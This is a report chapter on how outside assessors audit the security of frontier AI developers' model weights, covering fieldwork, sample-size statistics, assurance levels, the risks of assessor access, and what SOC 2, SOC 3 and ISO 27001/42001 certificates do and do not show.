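### The fieldwork

The audit starts with its scope. "Our model weights" is too vague a scope because a developer has many sets of them. Brundage and colleagues list saved versions from training, internal research models, models tuned for one customer, and custom weights in data centres that customers control. They warn that an audit can be right about the best-known product and still miss a riskier system elsewhere, and they want assessors to be free to widen the scope if they discover something during the audit. The scope must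 also name the attackers the controls are meant to stop. RAND's report on securing weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels that could serve as a shorthand.

The assessor then maps where the weights are and who can read them. The PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls, *AS 2201*, describes a similar procedure called a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's records, using the same documents and systems as the staff. A security assessor can follow one set of weights from the machines that trained it, through storage and backups, to the servers that answer customers. The company's inventory won't include copies that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot, so the assessor must also search for those. Weights are easier to map than research ideas. Another RAND report points out that a developer can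 centralise its weights on secured servers, while ideas also leak through conversations and visible screens.

The assessor next examines policies and logs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that documents represent intended designs, not working systems. Logs are better evidence, as long as the people who could break a rule can't edit them.

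Interviews help the assessor decide where to look. For example, an engineer who has worked night shifts may know how people bypass the second approval when the approver is asleep. The PCAOB does not accept interviews alone as sufficient evidence.

The assessor can also watch an approver handle some requests, but people tend to follow rules while an auditor is watching. The PCAOB ranks observation only one step above asking people about a control. Inspecting records ranks higher, and re-performing the control ranks highest. For example, the assessor could request a file with only one approval. The file could be a decoy, so the assessor would never need to handle the real weights.

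The Center for Audit Quality, a US body concerned with audits of public companies, warns in a discussion of financial controls that a sign-off on a review is little or no evidence by itself that the review works (CAQ, 2019). An approver who accepts 2,000 requests in a year, each within five seconds, still leaves a complete log. The assessor therefore needs to find out what the approver checked and whether she ever refused a request.

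These methods can test a control's design or its operation. A test of design checks whether the control would work if competent people operated it as prescribed. A rule requiring two approvals fails this test if an engineer can create a second account and use it to approve his own requests, even if every request in the log has two approvals. A test of operation checks whether people and machines followed the design. A well-designed control fails this test if someone switched it off for three weekends in March.

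A walkthrough is ordinarily enough to judge a control's design, but testing whether it operates as designed usually takes a longer period, and the PCAOB counts a longer period as more evidence. A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers design at one date, and a Type 2 report adds operation over a period. *Assessment Cases Overview*, from the US standards agency NIST, also lets assessors vary the effort, with three depths for each method and three sample sizes. "We tested the control" could therefore describe very different amounts of work.

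A security assessor should want to know about weak controls that the company has already replaced, because a thief who copied the weights in February still has them in December. Auditors of financial controls follow a different rule. If a company replaces a weak control before the date of the opinion, and the new one has run long enough to test, the auditor need not test the old one for that opinion. That rule makes sense for financial audits because the question there is whether the controls work at year-end.

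When a test turns up an exception, the assessor has to find out why. An approver who clicked the wrong button once is a smaller problem than software that skips the second approval whenever a server restarts. The assessor also checks whether another control, such as the limit on outgoing data, is strict enough to have stopped the theft anyway. Under the PCAOB's rules, the severity of a weakness depends on what could reasonably have happened, not on what did. A weakness can therefore be severe even if nothing was stolen, though the assessor would still want to check whether anything was.

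### What a clean sample proves

The assessor usually cannot examine every approval by hand, so it takes a random sample. The PCAOB's one-sentence rule on how much to test amounts to saying that more testing gives more evidence. Statistical methods can give more specific guidance on how large the sample should be.

Let p be the true share of requests in which the control failed. The chance that n random requests contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

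(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an assessor checks 25 requests and finds no exceptions, the 95% upper bound on the control's failure rate is 11.3%. A control that failed that often would still produce a clean sample of 25 one time in twenty. With 60 clean requests the bound is 4.9%, but a single exception among the 60 raises it to about 7.7%. For a clean sample of n items, the bound is roughly 3/n. Getting it below 1% takes 299 clean items, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

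Suppose a developer handled 2,000 requests for access to its weights last year, and the assessor checked 60 of them and found that all had the required second approval. That result would not be very surprising even if nearly 100 of the 2,000 requests had skipped the second approval. If exactly one had skipped it, the sample had a 3% chance of including that request.

This may be tolerable in a financial audit, because the auditor also tests the figures themselves, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. But an attacker needs only one failure and deliberately looks for it, for example by waiting for a weekend when the approver is away or finding a server that nobody updated.

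A worse problem is that the assessor could check all 2,000 requests and still miss an engineer who used an emergency account to copy the weights, because he never filed a request. The assessor therefore also has to start from the storage system's record of who read the weights and look for an approval matching each read.

An assessor with complete logs can compare every reading with every approval, which removes sampling error. When software enforces a rule, the assessor can test the rule a few times and then focus on who could have changed the software. For controls that depend on people, the assessor can sample risky cases separately, because a random sample may miss them. If emergencies make up 1% of requests, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing none. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them.

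None of this helps if the company has falsified the logs.

### How much the assessor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) deal largely with that possibility. They cover the safety of AI systems as well as security. The feasibility estimates below date from January 2026.

| Level | Access | What the assessor takes on trust | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one AI system through its programming interface, with a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Achievable, with early pilots done |
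| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, security documents, past incidents, interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one assessor is honest and competent | Not yet; possibly early 2027 |
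| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several independently chosen teams, surprise inspections, checks for tampered hardware | Very little, though a wholly new method of evasion could still succeed | Not yet; possibly late 2027 |

The two later dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that his institute is planning pilot audits, though it doesn't aim to be the auditor itself.

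AAL-1 is poorly suited to assessing the security of weights, because an assessor who only queries a model through its programming interface learns almost nothing about who can copy it. AAL-2 is the first level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to catch basic failures of security controls, or gaps between what a policy requires and what staff do. It would still miss a hidden system or a careful fraud. They guess, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Since $1 million is a small sum for a frontier developer, access is more likely than money to be the obstacle to AAL-2.

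### The file as a target

Giving the assessor more access improves the audit but makes the assessor's file more dangerous. The file may record where the weights are, along with the details most useful to an attacker, such as alarm settings and unfixed flaws. An intruder might otherwise need months to collect all this, and the assessor's office may be easier to break into than the developer's.

Data has leaked before through outsiders with legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers a model called LLaMA, and its weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had stolen access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and had used them to copy large volumes of data. An auditor's account would be just as useful to a thief, although neither case involved an auditor.

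*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, includes both cases. It drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier developers, and had support from Google. The report rates how much each kind of access adds to each kind of risk. It rates permission to alter a model as the most dangerous, but a security assessor does not need that permission. Test data and results rank among the least dangerous overall, although the risk of exposing them by accident is high. However, the taskforce was considering people who test models, and a list of weaknesses in the developer's own defences would surely rank higher than test data and results.

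Its proposals combine technical measures, which are the developer's job, with procedures and contract terms, which are mostly a joint responsibility. Assessors would work in logged sessions on systems that block data export, using credentials that expire automatically. They would pass security screening, see only the material they need, and destroy the data afterwards. Hurel and colleagues want the assessor's own security checked before access begins, and the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove they can handle sensitive material before they see any.

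All of these restrictions on the assessor also restrict the audit. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that reduced access can keep evaluators from finding risks. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", which is sensible if the assessor has a say in what is necessary, but a developer that decides alone could use this rule to narrow the audit's scope without saying so. Brundage and colleagues propose that an assessor draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

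The developer can keep its papers on site and have the assessor read them in a reading room. This protects the documents better than the information in them, since the assessor can remember details such as the name of an unguarded server. It also limits the assessor's time and tools. An assessor with three days to read 4,000 pages and no search software can report that the pages she read were consistent, but not that the rest were.

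**Company-owned devices.** A developer-owned laptop can block copying and record everything the assessor opens. But the record also shows the developer which controls are under suspicion, and it may clean up problems before the assessor examines them. The developer also controls what appears on the screen. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitored devices, but they also want test environments that the company can't observe or influence, and it is hard to have both on one machine. The assessor can protect its samples by getting the complete list of requests before choosing from it. If the developer is willing to fake the list, findings made entirely on its equipment still depend on its honesty.

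**Splitting knowledge within the team.** One person can examine the storage servers and another the staff accounts, so that a leak from either reveals only half of the defences. But thieves often combine small weaknesses. A forgotten account may be harmless until someone notices that it can reach a backup server, and two assessors who aren't allowed to compare notes won't notice. Someone therefore has to see all the findings, or the team can vouch only for the separate controls and not for the system as a whole. That person is presumably the lead assessor, whose notes then need the most protection.

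Background checks on assessors reduce the risk of hiring a spy, but they also shrink an already small pool of experts and may delay the work. If the developer does the vetting, it can reject a demanding assessor without explaining why. A team without a specialist in the chips that run the models, for example, should not give an opinion on attacks through those chips.

Destroying the assessor's file protects it from theft but also prevents a reviewer from inspecting it. Brundage and colleagues want the records to be good enough for another assessor to reproduce the work, and the accounting rules on working papers have a similar aim. Hurel and colleagues call for data to be destroyed but don't suggest when. One compromise would be to leave the sensitive evidence with the developer, under a contract that forbids deleting it, while the assessor keeps a record of its reasoning and a digital fingerprint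 of each document. A reviewer could later use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered the evidence. If the developer lost the evidence, though, the assessor would have trouble defending its opinion after a theft.

Expiring credentials cause a smaller problem of the same sort. Closing the assessor's account on the last day of fieldwork prevents anyone from misusing it afterward. But if the developer writes a week later to say it has removed the emergency account, the assessor can't check that without new access. Until the assessor can check, the exception should stay in the full report as unfixed.

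## SOC 2 reports and their public SOC 3 summaries

An assessor who records an unfixed exception needs rules about who may read the full report and what to tell everyone else. Accountants in the United States already have such rules for software and cloud companies. Their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), sets the standards for a family of reports called System and Organization Controls, or SOC. A SOC 2 report gives customers a detailed account of a company's controls, and a SOC 3 report gives the public a short opinion on them. (SOC 1 reports deal with controls that affect customers' financial statements.)

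Only certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign these reports, which AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page describes as services that CPAs provide. A firm of security engineers therefore can't issue a SOC 2 on its own. CPAs also need specialists on their teams, according to *A new frontier* in the AICPA's magazine, Journal of Accountancy. Other accountants periodically check each CPA firm's work through peer review.

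### What the company has to live up to

The assessor judges the company against the Trust Services Criteria, which AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) divides into five categories. Security covers unauthorised access, theft and damage. Availability concerns whether customers can reach the system, and processing integrity concerns whether it handles data completely and accurately. Confidentiality covers any secrets, while privacy covers only personal information. Tevora's *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), a guide from an audit firm, describes security as the foundation of every SOC 2 and the other four categories as optional.

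A report on security alone uses the "common criteria". Seventeen of these are principles from a general framework for internal control, on matters such as board oversight. Others cover access, operations, software changes and suppliers. Each of the four optional categories adds a few more criteria. A frontier developer would probably want to add confidentiality, because the AICPA's definition of it mentions trade secrets and intellectual property.

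Many of the criteria include the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2, those objectives come mainly from the commitments the company makes to its customers in contracts and public statements. Under one criterion, for example, the company must let only authorised staff physically access data centres and backups, but how strict the controls must be depends on what it has promised. A developer that has promised only to protect customers' data could get a clean opinion without the assessor judging how well it protects its model weights. If the developer also promised customers that organised criminals could not steal the weights, the assessor would have a reason to test that promise.

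The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion, such as checking the background of new employees. A company may adapt them, and the assessor doesn't have to check each one.

The AICPA doesn't allow accountants to use these criteria for a review, the weaker form of assurance. A developer therefore can't get a SOC 2 report that concludes only that nothing came to the assessor's attention to suggest a problem.

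A company can choose between a Type 1 report, which covers the design of its controls, and a Type 2 report, which also covers their operation. A Type 2 report can cover a short period. Fragment's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), a Type 2 report on a small software company, covers three months. If a company reviews its list of authorised users every quarter, an assessor looking at three months may see that control operate only once.

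The report is also somewhat out of date when it appears. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers April to September and is dated December. The AICPA lets a company display the SOC logo for up to 12 months after the report's date, although the company's controls could change much sooner.

### Inside a SOC 2 report

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research, has posted its own SOC 2 report online. *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a Type 1 report on the platform where METR tests AI models. Developers give METR confidential information, sometimes including the existence of unreleased models, so the report is an example of how an outside assessor can show that it protects that information.

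Insight Assurance, the accounting firm, concluded that METR's description of the platform met the AICPA's requirements and that METR had designed suitable controls as of 1 August 2025. It signed the opinion on 16 December, four and a half months later. The conclusion about design holds only "if its controls operated effectively", a condition that a Type 1 assessor doesn't test.

Next, management's assertion makes the same two claims in METR's own name. A much longer system description follows, covering METR's staff, software, data and procedures, and naming the products METR uses to detect intruders and manage passwords. A customer can learn that METR takes no more than three days to install a critical security fix or to remove a departing employee's access.

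The description also excludes METR's developer sandboxes, other accounts outside the production system, and Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform. METR relies on Amazon to guard the data centres and destroy old hardware, but Insight Assurance did not test whether Amazon does so, an exclusion accountants call a carve-out. METR or a delegate reads Amazon's own SOC 2 report each year, and a customer concerned about data centre security would also need to read it.

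The last section lists METR's controls under each criterion. In a Type 2 report, the assessor would also describe in this section how they tested each control and what they found, including any exceptions.

A SOC 2 report may also include duties for customers. A cloud company might assume, for example, that each customer closes the accounts of its own former employees. If a customer doesn't, the cloud company's clean opinion helps little. METR's report assigns customers no such duties.

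### What happens to an exception

Suppose a frontier developer commissions a Type 2 report for a year in which 400 people left the company. The assessor picks 25 of them and discovers that three kept access to a storage system that holds copies of model weights. The SOC 2 would contain an entry like this:

| Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company removes leavers' access to all systems within three days | Compared account records with departure dates for 25 leavers | Exception: 3 of the 25 still had access to a storage system after three days |

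From the 12% failure rate in the sample, an informed customer can estimate that about 48 of the 400 leavers kept access, though the usual statistical bound would allow for more than 100. The customer can ask which system was affected, how long the access lasted and whether anyone used it. The developer may already have answered some of these questions in a written response, for example by reporting that it has closed the accounts and found no sign of use.

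The assessor then has to decide whether the exception affects the opinion. The opinion is about whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company would keep its commitments, which is possible even if one control sometimes failed. If former staff could reach the storage system only through a central login that the company had disabled on their last day, the assessor could reasonably give a clean opinion. If the system also accepted a key that they had saved at home, the assessor should probably qualify the opinion, especially if the company had promised to protect the weights.

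If the auditor's opinion is clean, the three leavers do not appear in it. A customer has to find them in the test results, perhaps 50 pages later. Many customers probably don't read that far, particularly if their purchasing department only needs to confirm that a supplier has a SOC 2 report.

The SOC 3 report omits the exception. According to the AICPA, a SOC 3 report contains an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively but does not detail the tests or their results. It normally also includes management's assertion and a brief outline of the system and the company's main commitments. The public would therefore read that the developer's controls were effective throughout the year, in the same words the assessor would use for a company with no exceptions.

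If the assessor qualified the SOC 2, an accurate SOC 3 on the same controls and period would need the same qualification. The public could then learn about the leavers, but only if the developer published the SOC 3, which the AICPA's scheme doesn't require. The developer could give the SOC 2 to customers who insist on it and wait to publish a SOC 3 until a year when the assessor's opinion is unqualified.

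### Restricted use and general use

Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports because they worry that uninformed readers will misunderstand them, not to protect the company's secrets. Insight Assurance restricts METR's report to METR's management and to customers, prospective customers, business partners, their advisers and regulators who know enough about the system, the criteria and the limits of internal control. For example, a reader who doesn't know what a carve-out is might think that the assessor had inspected Amazon's data centres.

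The restriction concerns who should rely on the report, and it did not stop METR from publishing the document on its website. A company that wants to keep its SOC 2 report secret needs other protection, such as a confidentiality agreement with each reader. A frontier developer has reason to limit both reliance and access, because a full report on its weight security could mislead the public and help a thief steal the weights.

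An assessor can release a SOC 3 for general use because it leaves out most of the material that requires background knowledge. Salesforce, for example, offers its *SOC 3 Report* (2026) for download on its compliance site. The report covers security, availability and confidentiality for the Einstein and Agentforce AI products from September 2025 to January 2026. But a general reader still has to understand what the system includes and what the company promised, and may be less able to do so than the readers the AICPA considers qualified to use a SOC 2.

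The AICPA also has a report designed for the public from the start, SOC for Cybersecurity. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table on the US Department of Labor's website, compares it with the other two. Any organisation can commission one, whether or not it provides services to customers. The assessor normally examines the whole organisation's cybersecurity programme, and management must describe and take responsibility for all the controls in it, including those a supplier operates. This rules out the kind of carve-out METR used for Amazon.

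| Report | What the assessor gives an opinion on | Detailed tests and results | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | System description; design of controls on one date | No | Informed parties |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | System description; design and operation over a period | Yes | Informed parties |
| SOC 3 | Design and operation of controls | No | Anyone |
| SOC for Cybersecurity | Description of the security programme; effectiveness of its controls | No | Anyone, unless the assessor restricts it |

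SOC for Cybersecurity would suit a frontier developer in two other ways. The company sets its own cybersecurity objectives, so it could include protecting model weights even if it hasn't promised customers that it will. It may also use suitable criteria other than the AICPA's. In principle, an assessor could judge a developer against one of the security levels in RAND's report on model weights, if that level were precise enough to measure. However, the parties can narrow the examination to one system or business unit, so a reader still has to check the scope.

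No one seems to have published a count of how many companies have commissioned a SOC for Cybersecurity report. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists one among its public security credentials. Business customers already ask for a SOC 2 by name, and a company that has one may see little reason to pay for an examination of everything else it does.

### The reports that AI developers hold

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest Type 2 SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and all the categories except processing integrity. The previous report covered the six months immediately before. Customers can download the latest report after logging in. StackPosture (2026), a website that tracks companies' certificates, listed a public SOC 3 for OpenAI in June 2026, but OpenAI's announcements mention only the SOC 2.

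OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the products in scope, including ChatGPT Enterprise, versions of ChatGPT for schools and hospitals, the coding assistant Codex, and the interface other companies use to access OpenAI's models. The list does not mention training clusters, weight storage or internal research models.

Anthropic says it has SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API. Its public list of credentials does not include a SOC 3 report or the period covered by the SOC 2 reports, but anyone interested can request the documents. Both companies also hold ISO certificates, which come from a different system.

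Some copies of the model weights are presumably inside the systems that the assessors examined, because a model can't answer customers unless its weights are on the servers that run it. These product lists therefore don't prove that the assessors ignored the weights. TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a document from a state programme that approves cloud services, describes Claude for Enterprise as running in a production environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 Type 2 covers. A flaw in the login controls for those servers could put both customer data and weights at risk.

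But the developer has other copies. If it draws the boundary around the production system, as METR did, the assessor will not look at a checkpoint on a training cluster or a model that a researcher copied for an experiment. An unreleased model, which may be the most valuable one to steal, might not be on a customer-facing server. Even for copies inside the boundary, the assessor may have tested the controls mainly against promises about customer data.

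A customer with the full SOC 2 report can look in the system description to see whether training clusters and weight storage are in scope. The rest of the public doesn't have that description, and a line reading "SOC 2 Type 2" on a website doesn't show what the audit covered. OpenAI or Anthropic could publish a sentence saying whether those systems are in scope, which would help attackers very little.

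### General criteria for an unusual asset

The Trust Services Criteria have no requirements specific to AI. Schellman, a firm that performs SOC audits, acknowledges that the criteria were not designed to cover all the risks of AI, but points out that all five categories are relevant to it. The AICPA says it wrote the criteria "to provide flexibility in application and use for a variety of different subject matters", from a single type of information to a whole company.

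This is a good reply to the narrow complaint that the criteria don't mention AI. Model weights are valuable files, and the rules about access, monitoring and leavers apply to them as they do to a drug company's formulas. A list of AI-specific requirements could also go out of date quickly. When the AICPA last revised its guidance, it kept the criteria and changed only the points of focus and the notes on applying them, as EY (2022) explained to its clients. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* mentions a new point about cutting off remote workers' access as soon as they leave, which would apply to the three leavers at any kind of company.

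A more serious problem is that the criteria don't specify how capable an attacker the controls should stop. A payroll company that expects ordinary criminals and a frontier developer that expects foreign intelligence services can both receive clean opinions under the same criteria. The AICPA asks each company to identify the risks to its own objectives, so a developer with ambitious objectives should face a harder test, but the criteria don't require a developer with modest commitments to strengthen them. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard at least specifies which attackers it covers and which it excludes.

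The AICPA is preparing new criteria. In *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a training session, KPMG expects them to be specific to SOC 2 and SOC 3 and to include new considerations for AI. As of August 2026, according to Tevora, the AICPA had published neither a text nor a date. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists the 2017 criteria, with the 2022 points of focus, as still the available version on 1 November.

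KPMG plans to discuss AI topics including data quality, bias, model reliability, security and privacy. These matter to the many ordinary companies that have added AI to their products. Only a handful of companies need to stop a government from stealing a frontier model, so a standard for the whole software industry is unlikely to be designed for them. Those companies could still use the SOC 2 format by making a specific public commitment to customers about model weights, naming the attackers they mean to stop, and putting every system that holds a copy of the weights in scope.

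## ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

OpenAI and Anthropic also hold certificates under two international standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. In a SOC 2 or SOC 3 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls. An ISO certificate confirms that the company runs a management system, an organised way of finding risks, deciding what to do about them and checking that people do it. Two companies can hold the same certificate even if one is much more vulnerable to theft.

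The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write these standards but don't certify anyone. A company hires a certification body to audit it, and an accreditation body may vouch for the certification body.

### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

The company decides which parts of its business the system will cover and then assesses the risks to the information in those parts. A frontier developer might list the risk that an engineer copies model weights through an emergency account. It would then estimate how likely the theft is and how much harm it would cause, and compare the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept.

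The standard doesn't prescribe a formula, but one common method multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. If the developer gives the theft a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 5, the risk scores 10. A developer that accepts any score up to 12 can leave the emergency account as it is, while one that accepts only scores up to 8 has to act. Both could get the certificate because each developer chooses how much risk it will tolerate, though the auditor can object to scores that are inconsistent or have no basis.

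A company that has to act on a risk can add controls, stop the risky activity or buy insurance, although insurance won't recover stolen weights. Whoever is responsible for the risk must approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

The company then compares its chosen controls with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 controls, to check that it hasn't overlooked one it needs. Of these, 37 are organisational, 8 are about people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. They are general enough to suit very different organisations. For example, one covers preventing data leaks but doesn't set how much data may leave a server before an alarm goes off. Companies can also add their own controls.

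The company records its choices in a **statement of applicability**. This document lists the controls the company considers necessary, explains why, says whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any Annex A control. An invented extract for a frontier developer might look like this:

| Control | Needed? | In place? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights (Annex A) | Yes | Yes | Former staff could copy the weights |
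| Data leakage prevention (Annex A) | Yes | Not on the research cluster | Someone could send weights outside the company |
| Outsourced development (Annex A) | No | n/a | Employees write all the software |
| Second approval to read weights (the company's own) | Yes | Yes | One dishonest engineer could otherwise act alone |

A customer would learn more from this extract than from the certificate, but a thief would also learn more and would target the research cluster first. The certificate normally gives only the date or version of the statement of applicability. OpenAI lists such a statement on its Trust Portal.

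The certification body audits the company in two stages. In stage 1 it reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 it interviews staff, watches them work and samples records to see whether the company follows its own system. A major failure, such as never having done a risk assessment, blocks the certificate until the company has fixed it. For a minor failure, such as a few late reviews of access rights, an acceptable plan to fix it is normally enough. The public certificate doesn't list minor failures, so a reader can't tell whether a company had ten or none.

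Certificates run for three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a full renewal audit at the end, as Salesforce's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Certificate* page explains. IBM's cloud infrastructure business, for instance, had a certificate due to expire on 1 October 2026. Bureau Veritas (2026), its certification body, did the renewal audit in August and issued a new certificate that expires on 1 October 2029.

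A SOC 2 report gives the assessor's opinion on a past date or period, whereas an ISO certificate is valid until an expiry date months or years away, as long as the company maintains its management system. The certification body can suspend a certificate early, and a customer's saved copy won't show the suspension. Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* directs readers to an online directory where they can check whether its clients' certificates are still in force.

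### Reading a certificate line by line

Google has posted a six-page certificate that contains most of the details a reader should look for. EY CertifyPoint (2024), a certification body in Amsterdam that belongs to the accounting firm EY, reissued it in January 2024. It expired that May, so it is useful as an example but not as evidence of Google's current security.

| Line | What the certificate says | What a reader can take from it |
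|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Google LLC, Mountain View | It doesn't name DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Google met the 2022 edition, the one with 93 controls |
| Scope | Enterprise customers, and "selected production infrastructure" | Google left some infrastructure out, without saying which |
| Sites | More than 100 data centres and more than 100 offices | A customer can check whether a particular site is listed |
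| Statement of applicability | Dated 11 August 2023, with all 93 Annex A controls in scope | Google excluded no control, and a customer knows which version to ask for |
| Certification body | EY CertifyPoint | A customer can ask it whether the certificate is genuine |
| Accreditation | The wording names no accreditation body | The reader has to find a logo or search a register |
| Dates | Issued 3 May 2021, reissued 25 January 2024, expired 14 May 2024 | Reissuing the certificate did not start a new three years |

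A health-data certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2025) issued to Google is clearer about accreditation. It gives an accreditation number and names Cofrac, the French accreditation body.

The 2024 certificate doesn't mention AI models or their weights. Google presumably kept copies of Gemini's weights at some of the listed sites, but the certificate doesn't show whether the servers holding them were part of the selected infrastructure or whether the auditors sampled those servers' controls. It also doesn't indicate that the certified management system covered the clusters where Google trains new models.

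The list of sites doesn't settle this. It includes offices in London, where DeepMind is based, but identifies them only by city, not by building or team. The London data centres are numbered 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so Google might have closed the second or left it out of scope.

Having all 93 controls in scope also doesn't show that they are strong. A company can meet the control on access rights by reviewing its list of authorised users once a year or once a day, if its own risk assessment supports the choice. EY CertifyPoint says in the small print that it offers no "form of assurance" about how well Google performs against the standard. An assessor who signed a clean SOC 2 Type 2 opinion could not add that disclaimer, because the opinion is about how well the controls performed.

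One company can also hold several certificates with different scopes. EY CertifyPoint (2025) has certified the system behind Google's advertising business until May 2027, and a separate certificate covers Google Cloud until the same date. The statement "Google is ISO 27001 certified" would be true even if only the advertising certificate existed.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same method to AI. The company identifies the risks of the AI systems it develops or uses, chooses controls, writes a statement of applicability and goes through the same cycle of audits. It must also assess how its AI could affect individuals and society, which ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't require.

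ISO/IEC 42001 has its own Annex A, with 38 controls in nine groups: AI policies, staff roles, resources such as data and computers, impact assessments, development, data quality, information for users, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. No group is devoted to security. The standard lists security among the goals a company might adopt, and a developer that identified the theft of its weights as a serious risk would have to decide how to treat it. But a company that lets anyone download its weights could also earn the certificate if it managed its models' other risks properly.

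Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Google (2024) was less careful when it announced its certification, which it said "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". This presents a certificate for a management system as a judgement on a product. Certification bodies try to prevent this. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* for Lumen, a telecommunications company, says that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services.

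Schellman also certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic (2025) described the result as independent validation that it had "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". This description is closer to what an auditor checks, although a reader could still mistake it for a finding that the risks are low.

### Which developers hold them

The table draws on several large developers' public descriptions of their own certificates, including OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, Anthropic's list of credentials, *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), and Google Cloud's list of services, updated in July 2026.

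| Developer | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The API, Codex, and versions of ChatGPT for large companies, education, teachers and healthcare | Consumer and business "products and models" |
| Anthropic | Listed for commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API | Its AI management system |
| Google | Many cloud services, including generative AI on Vertex AI and Gemini for Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
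| Amazon | Many cloud services, including Bedrock but not Bedrock Marketplace | Bedrock and three other AI services |

Microsoft has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. The French developer Mistral says in *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* that it "complies with" ISO 27001, and refers customers to its Trust Center for the reports. That is a weaker claim than "certified", because a company can say it complies with a standard without hiring an auditor.

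OpenAI's ISO/IEC 42001 system covers its models by name, in OpenAI's role as both producer and provider of AI. Its published ISO/IEC 27001 scope lists products. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is therefore wider in scope, but it provides less information about protection against theft. OpenAI has made its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate public, so customers can read the exact scope.

A developer's certificate may not cover every company that holds its weights. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI both offer Anthropic's Claude models, so a customer concerned about the copies of Claude on those services would need to check Amazon's and Google's certificates as well as Anthropic's. The same model can also be available through both certified and uncertified products. Google's models, for example, are available through both AI Studio and Vertex AI. When a user called wdym asked on Google's developer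 forum, *Is Google AI Studio ISO 27001/SOC2 certified?*, the reply was that it was not, and that organisations needing a certificate should use Vertex AI. The reply is undated and may be wrong or out of date.

Companies often display these certificates beside badges that mean much less. OpenAI's page says the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has "evaluated" some of its products, but the badge below reads "Self-Assessment". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* also show a self-assessment for Grok, which is a questionnaire answered yes, no or not applicable.

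Announcements of surveillance audits are also of limited use. AWS reported that its first ISO/IEC 42001 surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. That is a good result for what the auditors sampled, but a company whose auditors had found problems could have kept its certificate and announced nothing.

### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

There is little evidence on whether certified companies have fewer breaches, and some of the boldest claims come from people who sell certification. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* reports that none of the victims it looked at held a certificate. This is uninformative unless we know how many similar companies were certified. Suppose PECB had looked at 20 victims, and one in 20 comparable companies held a certificate. Even if certificates had no effect, there would be about a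 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of the victims was certified.

PECB adds that the victims were either not using the standard or not using it properly. By that reasoning, no breach could count against the standard, because it assumes that any certified victim applied the standard badly.

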